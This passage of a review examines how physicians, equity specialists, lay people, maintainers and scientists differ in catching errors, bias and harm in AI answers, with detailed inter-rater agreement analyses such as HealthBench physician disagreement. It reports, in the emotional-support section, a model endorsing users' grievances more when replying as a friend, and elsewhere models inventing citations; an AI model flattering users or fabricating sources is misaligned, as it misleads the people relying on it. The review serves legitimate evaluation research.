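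For some kinds of bias, an answer key may have no fact to record. One of the study's examples is an answer that correctly says people in a certain group tend to have their cancer diagnosed later, but doesn't mention their poorer access to diagnosis. Whether this omission is a fault depends partly on what a health answer is for. A physician may think a patient needs only the medical facts, while an equity specialist may think leaving out the cause makes the group look responsible for the late diagnoses.

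### Two readings of the public's higher rate

Pfohl and colleagues offer two explanations for the public's higher rate of reporting bias, and both may be partly true. The 262 members of the public may have noticed more bias because they had a wider range of experience than the 20 professionals. They may also have been cautious and reported bias when they lacked the expertise to judge an answer.

Some differences within the public fit the first explanation. Black participants reported bias in 58.6% of their ratings and white participants in 37.1%, and the gap remained significant after adjustment for age and gender. People who have experienced prejudice in health care may recognise it more readily in an answer.

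Age made an even larger difference. Participants aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68.3% of ratings, compared with 21.7% for those aged 65 or over. The older group's rate was almost the same as the equity specialists'. Older people have usually seen more of the health system, so experience as a patient doesn't seem to explain the difference. Younger people may know more about how language can stereotype, or they may have a broader idea of what counts as bias.

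The majority vote is weak evidence that the public noticed the same problems. Krippendorff's alpha for whether an answer was biased was only 0.02 among the public, barely above chance. If the public's verdicts of significant, minor and no bias had been scattered at random over the answers, majorities of three would have flagged about 57 of the 238, counting three-way splits as no bias. The actual number was 50. (The two professional groups had alphas of only 0.09 and 0.12.)

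People with different experiences may recognise different real problems, so low agreement doesn't prove that the public was guessing. A better test would look at which answers people flagged. If experience explains the higher rate, Black participants should stand out most on answers about Black patients, whereas if caution explains it, the public's extra flags should be concentrated on technical answers. Some people may also have been reacting to an offensive question, or reporting bias when an answer was just poor. The researchers acknowledge that all three groups may have reported poor answers as biased.

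### Three physicians checking drug advice

Factual errors should be easier to agree on than bias. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) used 70 questions that health professionals, nearly all of them physicians, had sent to a hospital's drug information centre in Hannover, Germany. Three physicians read the centre's answers alongside answers from ChatGPT 3.5, already an old model, and judged whether each answer contained false information.

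| Evaluator | Experience | Field | Errors found in ChatGPT's answers | Errors found in the centre's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 1 year | Internal medicine and clinical toxicology | 45.7% | 5.7% |
| Advanced | 4 years | Internal medicine | 32.9% | 7.1% |
| Expert | 23 years | Clinical pharmacology | 55.7% | 17.1% |

Krichevsky and colleagues say that these rates reflected the evaluators' expertise. The expert found the most errors, but the beginner found more than the colleague with four years' experience. The order fits the evaluators' fields better than their years of practice, since toxicology is closer to a drug information centre's work than general internal medicine is. There was only one evaluator at each level, so the differences could also be purely individual.

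The expert reported errors in the centre's answers three times as often as the beginner did, but may have been stricter as well as more knowledgeable. The evaluators sometimes counted an omission as an error, and no independent reviewer checked which of the reported errors were real. The three evaluators largely agreed on the overall quality of the answers (alpha = 0.79), but agreed much less on whether an answer contained an error (alpha = 0.49).

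The evaluators could also tell which answers came from ChatGPT. The researchers had removed phrases that gave it away, but each evaluator still identified it at least 69 times out of 70. All three are authors of the paper, so they may have looked harder for errors in ChatGPT's answers.

Two other investigators identified what they considered ChatGPT's most serious errors. It had described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller, and tazobactam, which doctors give with an antibiotic, as a sedative. Anyone who regularly handles these drugs would probably notice such mistakes, whatever their seniority. *Human-Level and Beyond* (2025), which tested pharmacists on reviewing prescriptions, similarly found no consistent advantage for higher ranks. On its harder questions, the most junior group got 22.4% completely right, the middle group 20.0% and the most senior 23.3%.

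### Whether patients notice harmful advice

Patients seem to miss some dangers that physicians see, but the best-known evidence for this is weaker than it looks. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues (2024) had 64 patients and 15 specialist physicians in Germany rate ChatGPT-4's answers to 100 questions from a medical website. Three specialists in the relevant field read each answer, and 16 answers were marked as potentially harmful by at least one specialist.

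The specialists gave these 16 answers an average of 3.93 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 4.59 for the rest. Patients rated both groups of answers about equally. The researchers concluded that patients can't recognise harmful advice by themselves.

But the researchers did not ask the patients about harm. The patients rated only how empathetic the answer was and whether it would have helped them, so they had nowhere to record doubts about a particular piece of advice.

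The specialists were not much more consistent. For 15 of the 16 answers, only one of the three saw any potential harm. They gave 17 warnings in 48 judgements, so they too usually saw no danger in these answers. The gap in usefulness scores is also partly circular, because a physician who considers an answer harmful will mark it as less useful.

In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, a study of inflammatory bowel disease, physicians rated doctors' answers as more accurate than ChatGPT's, while patients rated ChatGPT's as slightly more accurate. Both groups thought ChatGPT's answers were more complete, so patients may have taken completeness as a sign of accuracy.

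Other studies ask professionals and the public different questions. In *AfriMed-QA* (2024), a test of medical models for African countries, clinicians looked for mistakes, omissions and potential harm, while people without clinical training judged whether answers were relevant and helpful. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) had five physicians and ten lay people rate the same answers, but only the physicians rated accuracy and harm. The lay people rated how trustworthy, understandable and practical the answers were. Dividing the questions this way is reasonable for studying what each group values, but it can't test the underlying assumption that lay people can't help find errors.

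### Literal errors and clinical judgement

Lay people can be good at finding errors when they have a text to check against. In *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance*, Kaumenova, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) had language models play both a patient and a coach who explains how to prepare for a colonoscopy. An attending physician, a medical resident, a medical student and a lay person checked the coach's answers against a hospital's written instructions.

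On the 50 conversations that all four rated, the three medical raters agreed 82% of the time. Adding the lay rater lowered agreement only to 79%. The lay rater followed the instructions closely and made one factual mistake, believing that patients may eat gummy bears the day before the procedure.

DeepSeek-R1, a language model that also checked the answers, was similarly strict. It flagged one answer for wrongly classing Tylenol as an anti-inflammatory drug. The medical raters had let this pass because they were more concerned about blood thinners such as warfarin. They had also accepted an answer that didn't specify low-fibre noodles for instant ramen, because most instant ramen is low in fibre.

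Clinical experience may therefore lead people to overlook errors they think are harmless. This is useful if a hospital wants to know which answers are dangerous, but less useful if it wants a complete list of mistakes. It also affects the scoring. The researchers used the medical raters' verdicts as the correct answers, so a checker that caught the Tylenol error would lose points.

The lay rater was the paper's first author, who works in a linguistics department and so was not a typical member of the public. This rater was also the only one who knew which model had written each answer. The result shows that one careful person who knows the instructions well can check answers against them, but not that patients would do the same.

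### What lay people miss in emotional support

Written instructions don't help in judging whether a chatbot agrees too quickly with someone who is upset. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-5.6's replies to people who had vented or asked for advice on Reddit. They distinguished between soothing the person, offering another way to see the situation, and endorsing the person's view of what happened and who was to blame. Endorsement can be appropriate, but it can also strengthen a mistaken grievance.

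Two annotators from a university counselling programme marked these behaviours in 60 replies. Lay people recruited online then judged the same replies, about three to a reply. The table compares the trained annotators' verdict with the lay majority's, only for cases where both annotators agreed.

| Behaviour | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 41% | 1.3 |
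| Offering another view | 67% | 20% | 1.3 |
| Endorsing the person's view | 60% | 14% | 1.3 |

Chi and colleagues emphasise that the lay majorities missed 12 of the 30 agreed instances of endorsement. But d′ is about the same for all three behaviours, so lay people were apparently no worse at recognising endorsement than at recognising comfort; they were more reluctant to report it. Asking them to flag endorsement when in doubt might therefore recover some of the missed cases but also produce more false alarms.

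The figures are rough because they rest on only 30 instances, which leaves a plausible range of 42% to 75% for the detection rate. The trained annotators also found endorsement hard to judge, agreeing with a kappa of only 0.40, compared with 0.80 for soothing. Excluding the cases they disagreed on probably left the clearer ones, so lay people might do worse on the excluded cases.

When the researchers told GPT-5.6 to reply as a close friend, it endorsed people's views more often than when it replied as a therapist. The lay raters found the two styles about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. A company that asked people only to rate general quality or pick the reply they preferred could easily miss the difference. However, these raters were reading replies to strangers, and someone in a quarrel might judge a reply to their own message differently.

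### Few comparisons across health occupations

Very few studies seem to compare nurses, pharmacists or community health workers with physicians as raters of the same AI answers. A night nurse might plausibly catch an unworkable schedule for turning a patient in bed that a physician would approve, but researchers have apparently not tested anything like this directly.

*ASHABot* (2024) describes a chatbot for community health workers in India. Doctors, auxiliary nurse-midwives and community health officers all wrote their own answers to 50 questions, and a language model compared the chatbot's answers with theirs. This used all three groups' knowledge of what a good answer contains, but didn't use their ability to spot bad answers. Only two doctors rated the chatbot's answers by hand.

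In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, a study in Rwanda, six senior clinicians judged the models' answers. Senior clinicians can check whether an answer is medically correct, but frontline staff may know better which advice they can follow with the equipment and time they have. In *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care*, 62 primary care professionals scored instructions written by language models, and their opinions sometimes differed widely. The scores for each clinical scenario combine all the professionals' ratings, so they can't show whether occupation explains any of the differences.

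*Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) used only physicians to grade answers for bias. It recommends adding graders from other professions, and patients, who might notice biases less obvious to people who provide care. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases in HealthBench, a large test of medical AI. A study with graders from several occupations would therefore need several people from each.

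## Disagreement among physicians who grade the same AI answers

Physicians don't all apply the same standard when they grade AI answers, so a company that hires one physician as a grader can't assume the verdicts represent the profession's. How much physicians agree depends on what they are grading. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), they agreed 88% of the time on emergency cases from one hospital and 77% of the time on a set of teaching cases. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) reports 84% agreement, with a kappa of 0.61, on whether answers were correct. Physicians can agree much less when they judge whether an answer was appropriate.

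### How physicians wrote and applied HealthBench's criteria

OpenAI's HealthBench, the medical AI test mentioned earlier, has produced an unusually large set of physicians' judgements. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote criteria for grading answers in 5,000 conversations about health. Language models generated most of the conversations from situations that physicians listed.

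Each criterion describes something an answer might do and has a positive or negative point value, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. For a conversation about sudden chest pain, one criterion might add points for telling the person to call an ambulance, and another might deduct points for recommending rest. The grader marks each criterion as met or not met. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), the grader is GPT-4.1 and the median number of criteria per conversation is 11.

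Physicians also graded answers by hand to check GPT-4.1's grading. They used 34 general criteria for behaviour such as referring emergencies, which several physicians had validated. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* reports that physicians agreed with each other 55% to 75% of the time, and that GPT-4.1 agreed with them about as often.

In that paper, Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of the hand-made judgements, from 186 physicians. They defined a case as one answer checked against one criterion. About 94% of the 29,511 cases had exactly two graders. Graders disagreed on 22.5% of all 29,511 cases, which is the disagreement rate given earlier.

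This implies that physicians agreed about 78% of the time, above the 55% to 75% range. The range probably comes from a different measure, macro F1, which weights the rarer "not met" verdicts equally with the common "met" ones. Macro F1 between physicians was 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the conversation's theme.

Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so chance alone would produce 65% agreement, and kappa is only about 0.38.

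### How much depended on the physician

Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in strictness among physicians explained little of their disagreement. They coded each verdict as 1 or 0 and estimated how much of the variation came from the physician and how much from the criterion. The physician accounted for 2.4%, which means that most physicians' pass rates were within about seven percentage points of the average. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians changed the disagreement rate by 0.06 points.

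So strictness explains little of the disagreement. Replacing one physician with another could still change which cases fail, because two physicians can both pass 76% of cases and fail different ones.

The criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variation, because some criteria are much easier to meet than others. Neither the criterion nor the physician explained 81.8%, which the paper interprets as noise in physicians' judgements. But some of that share must come from real differences between answers. Suppose one answer tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance and another doesn't. If both physicians pass the first and fail the second, they agree completely, but their verdicts still vary from one answer to the other, and this adds to the unexplained variation.

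The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the 81.8% is disagreement. With verdicts coded as 1 or 0, the variance due to disagreement is half the share of pairs that disagree. Pairs disagreed 22% of the time, so disagreement accounts for 0.11 of the total variance of 0.181, or about 61%, including the 2.4% due to strictness.

| Source of variation in the verdicts | Approximate share |
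|---|---|
| How strict the physician was overall | 2% |
| Which criterion the physician applied | 16% |
| Differences between answers that physicians agreed on | 23% |
| Disagreement about particular cases | 58% |

Disagreement is still the largest part, but it is well short of 82%.

The choice of criterion explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Criteria that called for value judgements caused slightly more disagreement than factual ones. Several physicians had already vetted all 34 criteria, so rewriting criteria could still be worthwhile for developers. The result is weak evidence about the thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations.

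Physicians also disagreed no less when they seemed to be grading within their own specialty. This is weak evidence that specialist knowledge doesn't matter, because Borgohain and Mariathas didn't know the physicians' specialties. They had a language model assign each conversation to a specialty, then assumed each physician belonged to the specialty that came up most often in the cases that physician had graded. On average, that specialty covered only 42% of a physician's cases. Family and internal medicine together made up 41% of the conversations, so a cardiologist who graded a typical mixture could easily have been classed as a family doctor. Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge that the test could have missed a real effect.

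### Missing context and real medical uncertainty

Physicians disagreed much more when a conversation left out information they needed. Borgohain and Mariathas found this by comparing disagreement on 8,526 cases from conversations that HealthBench's physicians had labelled in a separate exercise. The labels separated conversations with uncertainty that more information could reduce, such as a missing detail or an ambiguous phrase, from those with only uncertainty that medicine can't yet resolve.

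| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Some that more information could reduce | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing information multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55 (confidence interval 2.13 to 3.06). If someone asks whether ibuprofen is safe without giving their age or other medicines, one physician may picture a healthy student and another a pensioner with kidney disease. Real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference, since physicians who know that the evidence is unclear can agree that an answer should say so.

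The labels explain only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, so most disagreement would probably remain even with better conversations, according to the paper. Still, complete information could prevent a useful number of disagreements. If it lowered the 28.0% disagreement rate to 13.2%, the overall rate in these cases would fall from about 19% to 13%, eliminating nearly a third of the disagreements.

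That estimate assumes that the missing information caused the extra disagreement. Physicians may have applied different criteria to these conversations, and some criteria are harder to agree on. They disagreed in 30% of cases about whether an answer asked for the context it needed, and in 19% about whether it expressed uncertainty properly. A better test would add the missing details to some of the conversations and have new physicians grade both versions.

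### Three psychiatrists with different outlooks

More information wouldn't settle every dispute between physicians. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers that four language models gave to invented messages about mental health. After spending 90 minutes reviewing the scales together and practising, the psychiatrists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential for harm.

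The physicians' agreement was poor on all eight criteria. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), a measure of agreement between graders, ranged from 0.087 for how clearly an answer explained the limits of what an AI can do to 0.295 for active listening. Researchers commonly treat values below 0.40 as poor.

The psychiatrists differed more on answers about suicide and self-harm than on most other subjects, and least on ADHD. Jafari and colleagues emphasise the disagreement about suicide because mistakes there can be fatal, but the psychiatrists differed just as much on answers about hallucinations. The differences between subjects were modest. Scores typically differed from the panel's average by 0.60 points for suicide and 0.46 for ADHD.

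In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different way of judging. Expert A first considered whether an answer could hurt someone, and gave the highest scores overall. Expert B cared most about whether an answer would encourage the person to seek help, and considered a safe but cold answer a failure. Expert C, who gave the lowest scores, looked for awareness of the user's culture and circumstances.

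These outlooks help explain the scores for setting limits. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 because a high score required a reminder that the answer came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if an answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Their average scores differed by 1.7 points. Both positions are reasonable, and the two psychiatrists could interpret a sentence the same way but disagree about whether it was enough.

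Jafari and colleagues also point out that when Expert A gave an answer a 4 for setting limits, Expert C gave it a 2 in 96% of cases. This adds little, because Expert C gave 92% of all answers a 2. The comparison shows that the two psychiatrists applied different standards, but not that they ranked the answers in opposite orders.

HealthBench shows signs of the same kind of disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas accounted for individual physicians' standards on particular criteria, those standards explained about half of the variation they had first attributed to the criteria themselves. For example, a physician who is strict about emergency referrals but lenient about tone can look average overall.

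### How much three people can show

The psychiatrists' study is good evidence that qualified people can disagree on principle, but weak evidence about how often they do. Only one psychiatrist held each outlook, so the study can't separate the effect of caring about culture from Expert C's general strictness. The researchers also chose psychiatrists who differed in specialism, theoretical approach and the patients they treated, which probably produced more disagreement than three colleagues from one clinic would have.

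The psychiatrists were interviewed after they rated the answers, so the reasons they gave may be neater than the ones they had while rating. No psychiatrist rated the same answer twice, so some of the disagreement could come from individual psychiatrists rating inconsistently, as did the clinicians whom Goldberg's simple formulas outperformed.

An ICC can be low even when raters give similar scores. If the answers are similar in quality, small disagreements outweigh the real differences between the answers. The psychiatrists' average scores were between 3.6 and 4.2, and the typical score was about half a point from the panel's average. Expert C's strictness would also lower the ICC that Jafari and colleagues used, because it measures absolute agreement.

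Expert C's harm scores are also ambiguous. The paper says 5 is the best score on every scale, but later says higher harm scores mean more harm. Expert C gave the highest harm scores of the three, so this psychiatrist may have considered the answers either safer or more dangerous than the other two experts did.

Clinicians agreed much more on a similar subject in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026). Two psychologists and four counsellors or family therapists rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, most of whom showed some risk of suicide. Three of the six rated each conversation on five aspects of safety. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, compared with 0.15 for the psychiatrists' scores overall.

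These clinicians had different credentials but worked for the same employer and used the same form, which had 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts. They also received feedback on their agreement after every 30 conversations. The conversations probably varied more in quality than the answers the psychiatrists graded, which tends to raise alpha. Even so, the result suggests that shared instructions can matter more for agreement than a shared credential.

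The clinicians' disagreements didn't follow their professions in any obvious way. All three agreed on about three quarters of the ratings, and they split two to one on nearly all the rest. The psychologist disagreed with the other two in only 7 of the 113 splits. In the other 106, those two raters, both counsellors or therapists, disagreed with each other.

In more than a quarter of the disagreements between two clinicians, one rated the chatbot's behaviour as best practice and the other as potentially very harmful. Good agreement on a detailed form doesn't prove that the form's rules are right. The form treats failing to give a crisis helpline when one is needed as a serious fault, and a clinician who thinks that a helpline sometimes discourages people has nowhere to record that view.

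### How the remedy depends on the cause

When physicians disagree because they are imagining different patients, the easiest remedy is to describe the patient. Some information will always be missing, because real users leave things out, so a form could let raters write "safe unless the patient takes blood thinners" instead of forcing them to guess. Two physicians who write the same exception probably agree on the medical facts.

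More raters help when individual scores contain a lot of random error. If one rater's reliability is r, the average of k raters has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2026), Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues had 15 counselling experts rate 18 simulated counselling sessions in which an AI played both counsellor and client. On four of the five scales, a single expert's reliability was 0.20 to 0.26, while the estimate for an average of all 15 was 0.79 to 0.84. In practice, about nine experts rated each session, and the formula gives a reliability of 0.69 to 0.76 for an average of nine.

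Adding experts would help less on the fifth scale, which measured how well the counsellor responded to a client's arguments against changing. A single expert's reliability was 0.03, and the estimated reliability of 15 experts together was only 0.30. The simulated clients had hardly resisted, so the experts had little to judge. More realistic clients would probably have improved reliability more than another 15 experts.

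Averaging also does little to resolve a dispute over principle. By the same formula, averaging scores from 42 psychiatrists would bring the reliability for setting limits to 0.80, but a stable average wouldn't settle whether a chatbot must remind people that it is an AI. If Expert A gives an answer 4 and Expert C gives it 2, the average of 3 represents neither view.

Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their clinical outlook before they start grading, and that researchers report scores separately for each outlook. They also suggest sending the most disputed answers for human review. They doubt that longer training would help, because experts who discuss the scales until they agree may just be conforming. The agreement among Bentley's clinicians suggests that this view is too pessimistic for questions that raters can break down into specific behaviours.

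The dispute over limits can be split into two questions. One grading item could cover whether the answer says it comes from an AI, and all three psychiatrists would almost certainly agree on that. The other question is how many points the reminder deserves, which the company has to decide and should publish. If each psychiatrist gives only a single score out of 5, that decision is hidden and depends on which psychiatrists the company happened to hire.

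To choose between these remedies, researchers need to know how consistent each physician is. They could ask physicians to regrade a few dozen answers some weeks later, once the physicians have forgotten their first verdicts. Physicians who repeat their own verdicts but differ from their colleagues probably have different standards or picture different patients. Those who often contradict themselves need more raters alongside them, or an easier task. Neither the HealthBench data nor the psychiatrists' ratings include repeat grading, although the method works in pathology. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same breast biopsies twice repeated only 53% of their diagnoses of atypia, a borderline abnormality.

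### Clinicians who no longer see patients

Physicians with the same qualification can also differ in whether they still practise. In *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, Lamm, Herbener and colleagues (2026) provide a small hint that this matters. They asked 54 psychologists and medical doctors to rate replies to five invented messages from patients in an online therapy programme. Each message had one reply by a therapist and one by the AI model Llama 3.1. The raters didn't know which was which, and gave both almost the same score for overall quality, 3.96 for the therapists and 4.00 for the model.

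Five of the raters no longer treated patients. They consistently favoured the model's replies slightly more than the other raters did, by at most one point on the five-point scale.

The raters' written comments suggest a possible reason. Raters often described the model's replies as polished and empathetic but generic, and sometimes as too comforting, which could encourage patients to keep avoiding difficult things. Therapists who still treat patients see what happens when they don't challenge someone enough, so they may be quicker to notice this fault. That would fit the earlier prediction that practitioners are best at catching errors whose consequences they see in their own work.

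Lamm and colleagues consider the group of five too small to interpret with confidence. They compared raters on seven characteristics, so one difference could easily stand out by chance. Because the raters were a mix of psychologists and doctors, the inactive and active groups may have differed in credentials as well as current practice. A preference for the model's replies also doesn't show that the inactive clinicians missed any errors, because nobody had established which replies were better.

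## Which errors each group caught across the cases

In most of the seven cases, people who knew the subject, the local work or how language models tend to behave objected to output that others had accepted. But researchers rarely had both a fair comparison between groups and an independent record of the errors. The table shows the main comparison in each case.

| Case | Who was compared | Same outputs? | Right answers known? | What differed | Result |
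|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tools | Radiologists who labelled test images and radiologists who ran hospital trials | Mostly not | Rarely | Task and setting more than credential | The trials exposed faults that developers' tests had missed |
| Faulty advice | Child welfare screeners; lay people, medical students and doctors | Students and doctors only | Yes for photographs; risk scores recalculated later | Credential, practice and available information | Screeners overruled some wrong scores; students followed the AI more than doctors did |
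| Translation | Crowd workers and professional translators | Yes | No, but other professionals marked the errors | Training and practice together | Professionals separated human from machine translations far more clearly |
| AI-written text | Freelancers who did or didn't use models for writing | Yes, for the first 60 articles | Yes | Experience with models | Heavy users detected 93% of AI articles, the others 57% |
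| Code | Project maintainers and automated tests | Yes | No | Human review against tests | Maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that passed |
| Health answers | Physicians, equity specialists and the public | Yes, for 238 answers | No | Credential and background, with some overlap | Majorities flagged 4, 19 and 50 answers |
| Physician graders | Physicians and other physicians | Yes | No | Individual standards and assumptions | They disagreed on 22.5% of cases |

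Only a few comparisons used the same material for different groups and had right answers that researchers already knew. The material included the freelancers' articles, the skin photographs that doctors and students diagnosed, the mammograms that junior and senior radiologists rated, and the faulty Spanish translations at the language museum. None of these studies compared practitioners with people who had better credentials but less practice.

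### False statements and omissions

There is fairly good evidence that people catch more false statements about subjects they know. Experts in language technology left fewer wrong technical terms in translated abstracts than translators did. According to an AI answer in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, a diffractive optic works by reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. A scientist in the field pointed out that it works by diffraction, as the name suggests. All four terms in the AI's answer belong to optics, so a generalist would have had little reason to doubt it.

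Subject knowledge helps less when a whole profession has learned the same mistake. Only two of ten physicians and equity specialists flagged the false claim about skin thickness. When Pfohl and colleagues read the answers themselves, they also found that Med-PaLM 2 had given wrong numbers for some of the medical calculators it mentioned. Their form asked raters about bias, so a rater who spotted a wrong number had little reason to report it.

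Omissions are harder to catch, because the rater has to know what should have been there. Eight of ten scientists noticed unprompted that an AI answer had missed the main point of a paper they had written, but few raters know a subject that well. Subject experts who corrected translated abstracts were also relatively weak on errors of meaning, such as omissions.

Maintainers would normally object to missing tests, but METR told them to ignore this omission in the code study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), because nobody had asked the models to write tests. None of the cases involved planting omissions and counting how many each group found, so the evidence about which group catches them best is weak.

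### Output that does not fit local practice

The people who noticed local problems worked with the consequences. Thai nurses saw patients make wasted journeys, and maintainers saw code that broke their projects' conventions. Human raters gave zero to translations in the wrong variety of Arabic, though models had scored them highly. These examples are convincing, but human outsiders didn't judge the same outputs in any of them. Some outsiders might have noticed the problems too, particularly if they had read the project's guidelines or watched the clinic for a morning.

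*JuICE* (2026) has a better design for this class of error. Its 44 annotators came from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, and each had spent at least half their life in the country concerned. They marked cultural and linguistic errors in AI answers, and two models marked the same answers. A second annotator checked each error a person had marked, and both annotators checked each error a model had marked. Researchers can therefore count the errors that local people missed at first but recognised when they checked the models' marks.

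The design can't measure how much local knowledge helps, because nobody from elsewhere rated the answers. The local annotators also decided which errors were real, so an error that none of them recognised would count as a false alarm.

### Signs of machine writing and harm to particular groups

The largest gap between two groups of people is in recognising machine writing, where researchers knew who had written each article. But only nine freelancers took part, and nobody has tested whether heavy users also catch more false claims.

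The evidence is weakest for harm to particular groups, because physicians and equity specialists differed on some sets of answers but not others, and nobody knew who was right. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that physicians may look for biological explanations, equity specialists for social and historical ones, and the public for anything that conflicts with their own experience. If so, each group should catch problems that the others miss, but the study didn't test this.

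### A developer and scientists describing the same answers

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, by Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, directly compared the kinds of errors that people with different backgrounds name. Two scientists wrote 68 questions about their own papers. A fairly small open model answered from the text of the papers, and the scientists wrote feedback on each answer. The scientists and a model developer then labelled the errors.

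The developer and the scientists used 49 different labels between them, of which 20 were shared, 14 were used only by the developer and 15 only by the scientists. The developer's labels were mostly about extracting information, such as missing a figure or a table, while the scientists' were more about scholarly quality, such as vagueness, inconsistency and whether the answer would mislead a reader. In an answer about testing an array of microphones, the developer noted that crucial information was missing, and the scientist also recognised a mistake about the order of the tests.

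The two lists overlap more than the counts suggest. The developer's "referenced wrong equation or math symbols" and the scientists' "incorrect notation" could easily describe the same mistake, and each side had its own label for ignoring a large part of a paper. Four of the scientists' labels, including "thorough", are praise. (The paper counts 15 labels unique to the scientists but lists only 14.)

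The study also had only one developer, who already knew much of what the scientists had found because they were labelling the scientists' written feedback. It is therefore reasonable evidence that scientists and developers describe faults differently, but it provides little evidence about whether they would detect different ones.

A second experiment in the paper is more informative about detection. Ten other scientists read answers about their own papers, commented freely, and then worked through a checklist of 34 questions. The table shows how many noticed some of the errors at each stage.

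| Error in the AI's answers | Noticed unprompted | Noticed with the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Left out details | 8 | 1 |
| Got details wrong | 8 | 2 |
| Invented all or part of a citation | 1 | 8 |

Most errors counted in the last column seem to be ones a scientist hadn't already noticed. All ten scientists recognised when the AI had misunderstood their work, but almost none checked the citations until they followed the checklist. One scientist caught a false citation by chance, because it contained a mistake in their name.

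Anyone with a search engine can check whether a cited paper exists, so instructions may matter more than expertise for catching this error. The size of the checklist's effect is uncertain. The paper's text names only five of the eight scientists. Everyone used the checklist on a second look, and looking again might have helped by itself. Nobody counted how many false citations each scientist could have found. The scientists also found 34 questions tiring.

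### Several experts and several models

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) suggests that a company using several models as a cheaper substitute for several experts would get less variety in what they notice than it expects. Seven specialists in fields such as oncology, virology and pathology appraised 24 papers on whether a virus related to one found in mice causes breast cancer. Each paper went to three of the specialists and to four models: GPT-5, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

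When asked for a paper's limitations, the experts tended to name different but compatible ones. The models mostly repeated the same list, adapted to the paper. They also tended to leave out the same things, such as whether the sample was large enough, and were less likely than the experts to mention possible errors in the paper. An expert's list and a model's overlapped about as much as two experts' lists did, but two models' lists overlapped much more.

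A single model didn't necessarily notice less than a single expert. Each model's answers usually included points from several of the experts, and sometimes an important limitation that all three experts had missed. The models also wrote much longer answers, while experts often gave only one or two points and so had fewer chances to agree. GPT-5 scored the overlap, though the researchers checked a sample of its scores.

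It is also unclear how much the experts' lists differed because of their specialisms. Three virologists might also have listed different limitations from one another, but the study had no such panel for comparison.

Replacing a mixed panel with several models could therefore produce long, useful lists that all have the same gaps. If four models all fail to mention a small sample, their omissions are not four independent signs that the sample is adequate. Adding a second model may help more with misreadings than with omissions, because the two smaller models misread a few technical details but had no misreadings in common.

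Models from one developer can also share a bias. One paper only compared changes in mouse populations with breast cancer rates, but the two Gemini models judged that it met 8 and 10 of the 10 criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer. The GPT models were much closer to the experts on these criteria. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may share fewer gaps.

How people use a model can matter as much as which model they choose. A trainee researcher had found 13 contradictions in the papers. Given the full papers, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found only one of them, and the other two models found none. Given only the relevant passages, which someone first had to identify, GPT-5 found 12 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found 11.

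Models and experts may share fewer mistakes than models share with one another. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared two specially trained models with the majority vote of 48 experts on 89 pitches for management research. The models together judged 56 pitches correctly, and the experts 37. The experts' accuracy hardly depended on whether the models were right. The experts correctly judged 24 of the 56 pitches that the models got right (43%) and 13 of the 33 that the models got wrong (39%).

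Dropping the experts would lose those 13 correct verdicts, but keeping them helps only if someone can tell when to believe them, and the paper gives no rule for that. The 13 correct verdicts also aren't evidence that experts have special insight into pitches that models misjudge, because anyone who was right on a random 42% of pitches would have got about 14 of those 33 right.

### Why the cases differ

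Some raters, such as freelancers who edit AI text, probably get much better feedback than others. Feedback can also come sooner for one kind of error than for another. Lebovitz and colleagues cite estimates that American radiologists miss up to 12% of breast cancers on the first mammogram, and that fewer than half of the patients they recall for more imaging have cancer. A recalled patient usually gets an answer soon, but a missed cancer may not be discovered for a year or more. Radiologists therefore have more chances to learn from their false alarms than from their misses.

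People in these cases also had different amounts of context. Call screeners had the call and the family's records, while some translators saw only isolated sentences. When a practitioner does better than a credentialed outsider, it may be because they had more information.

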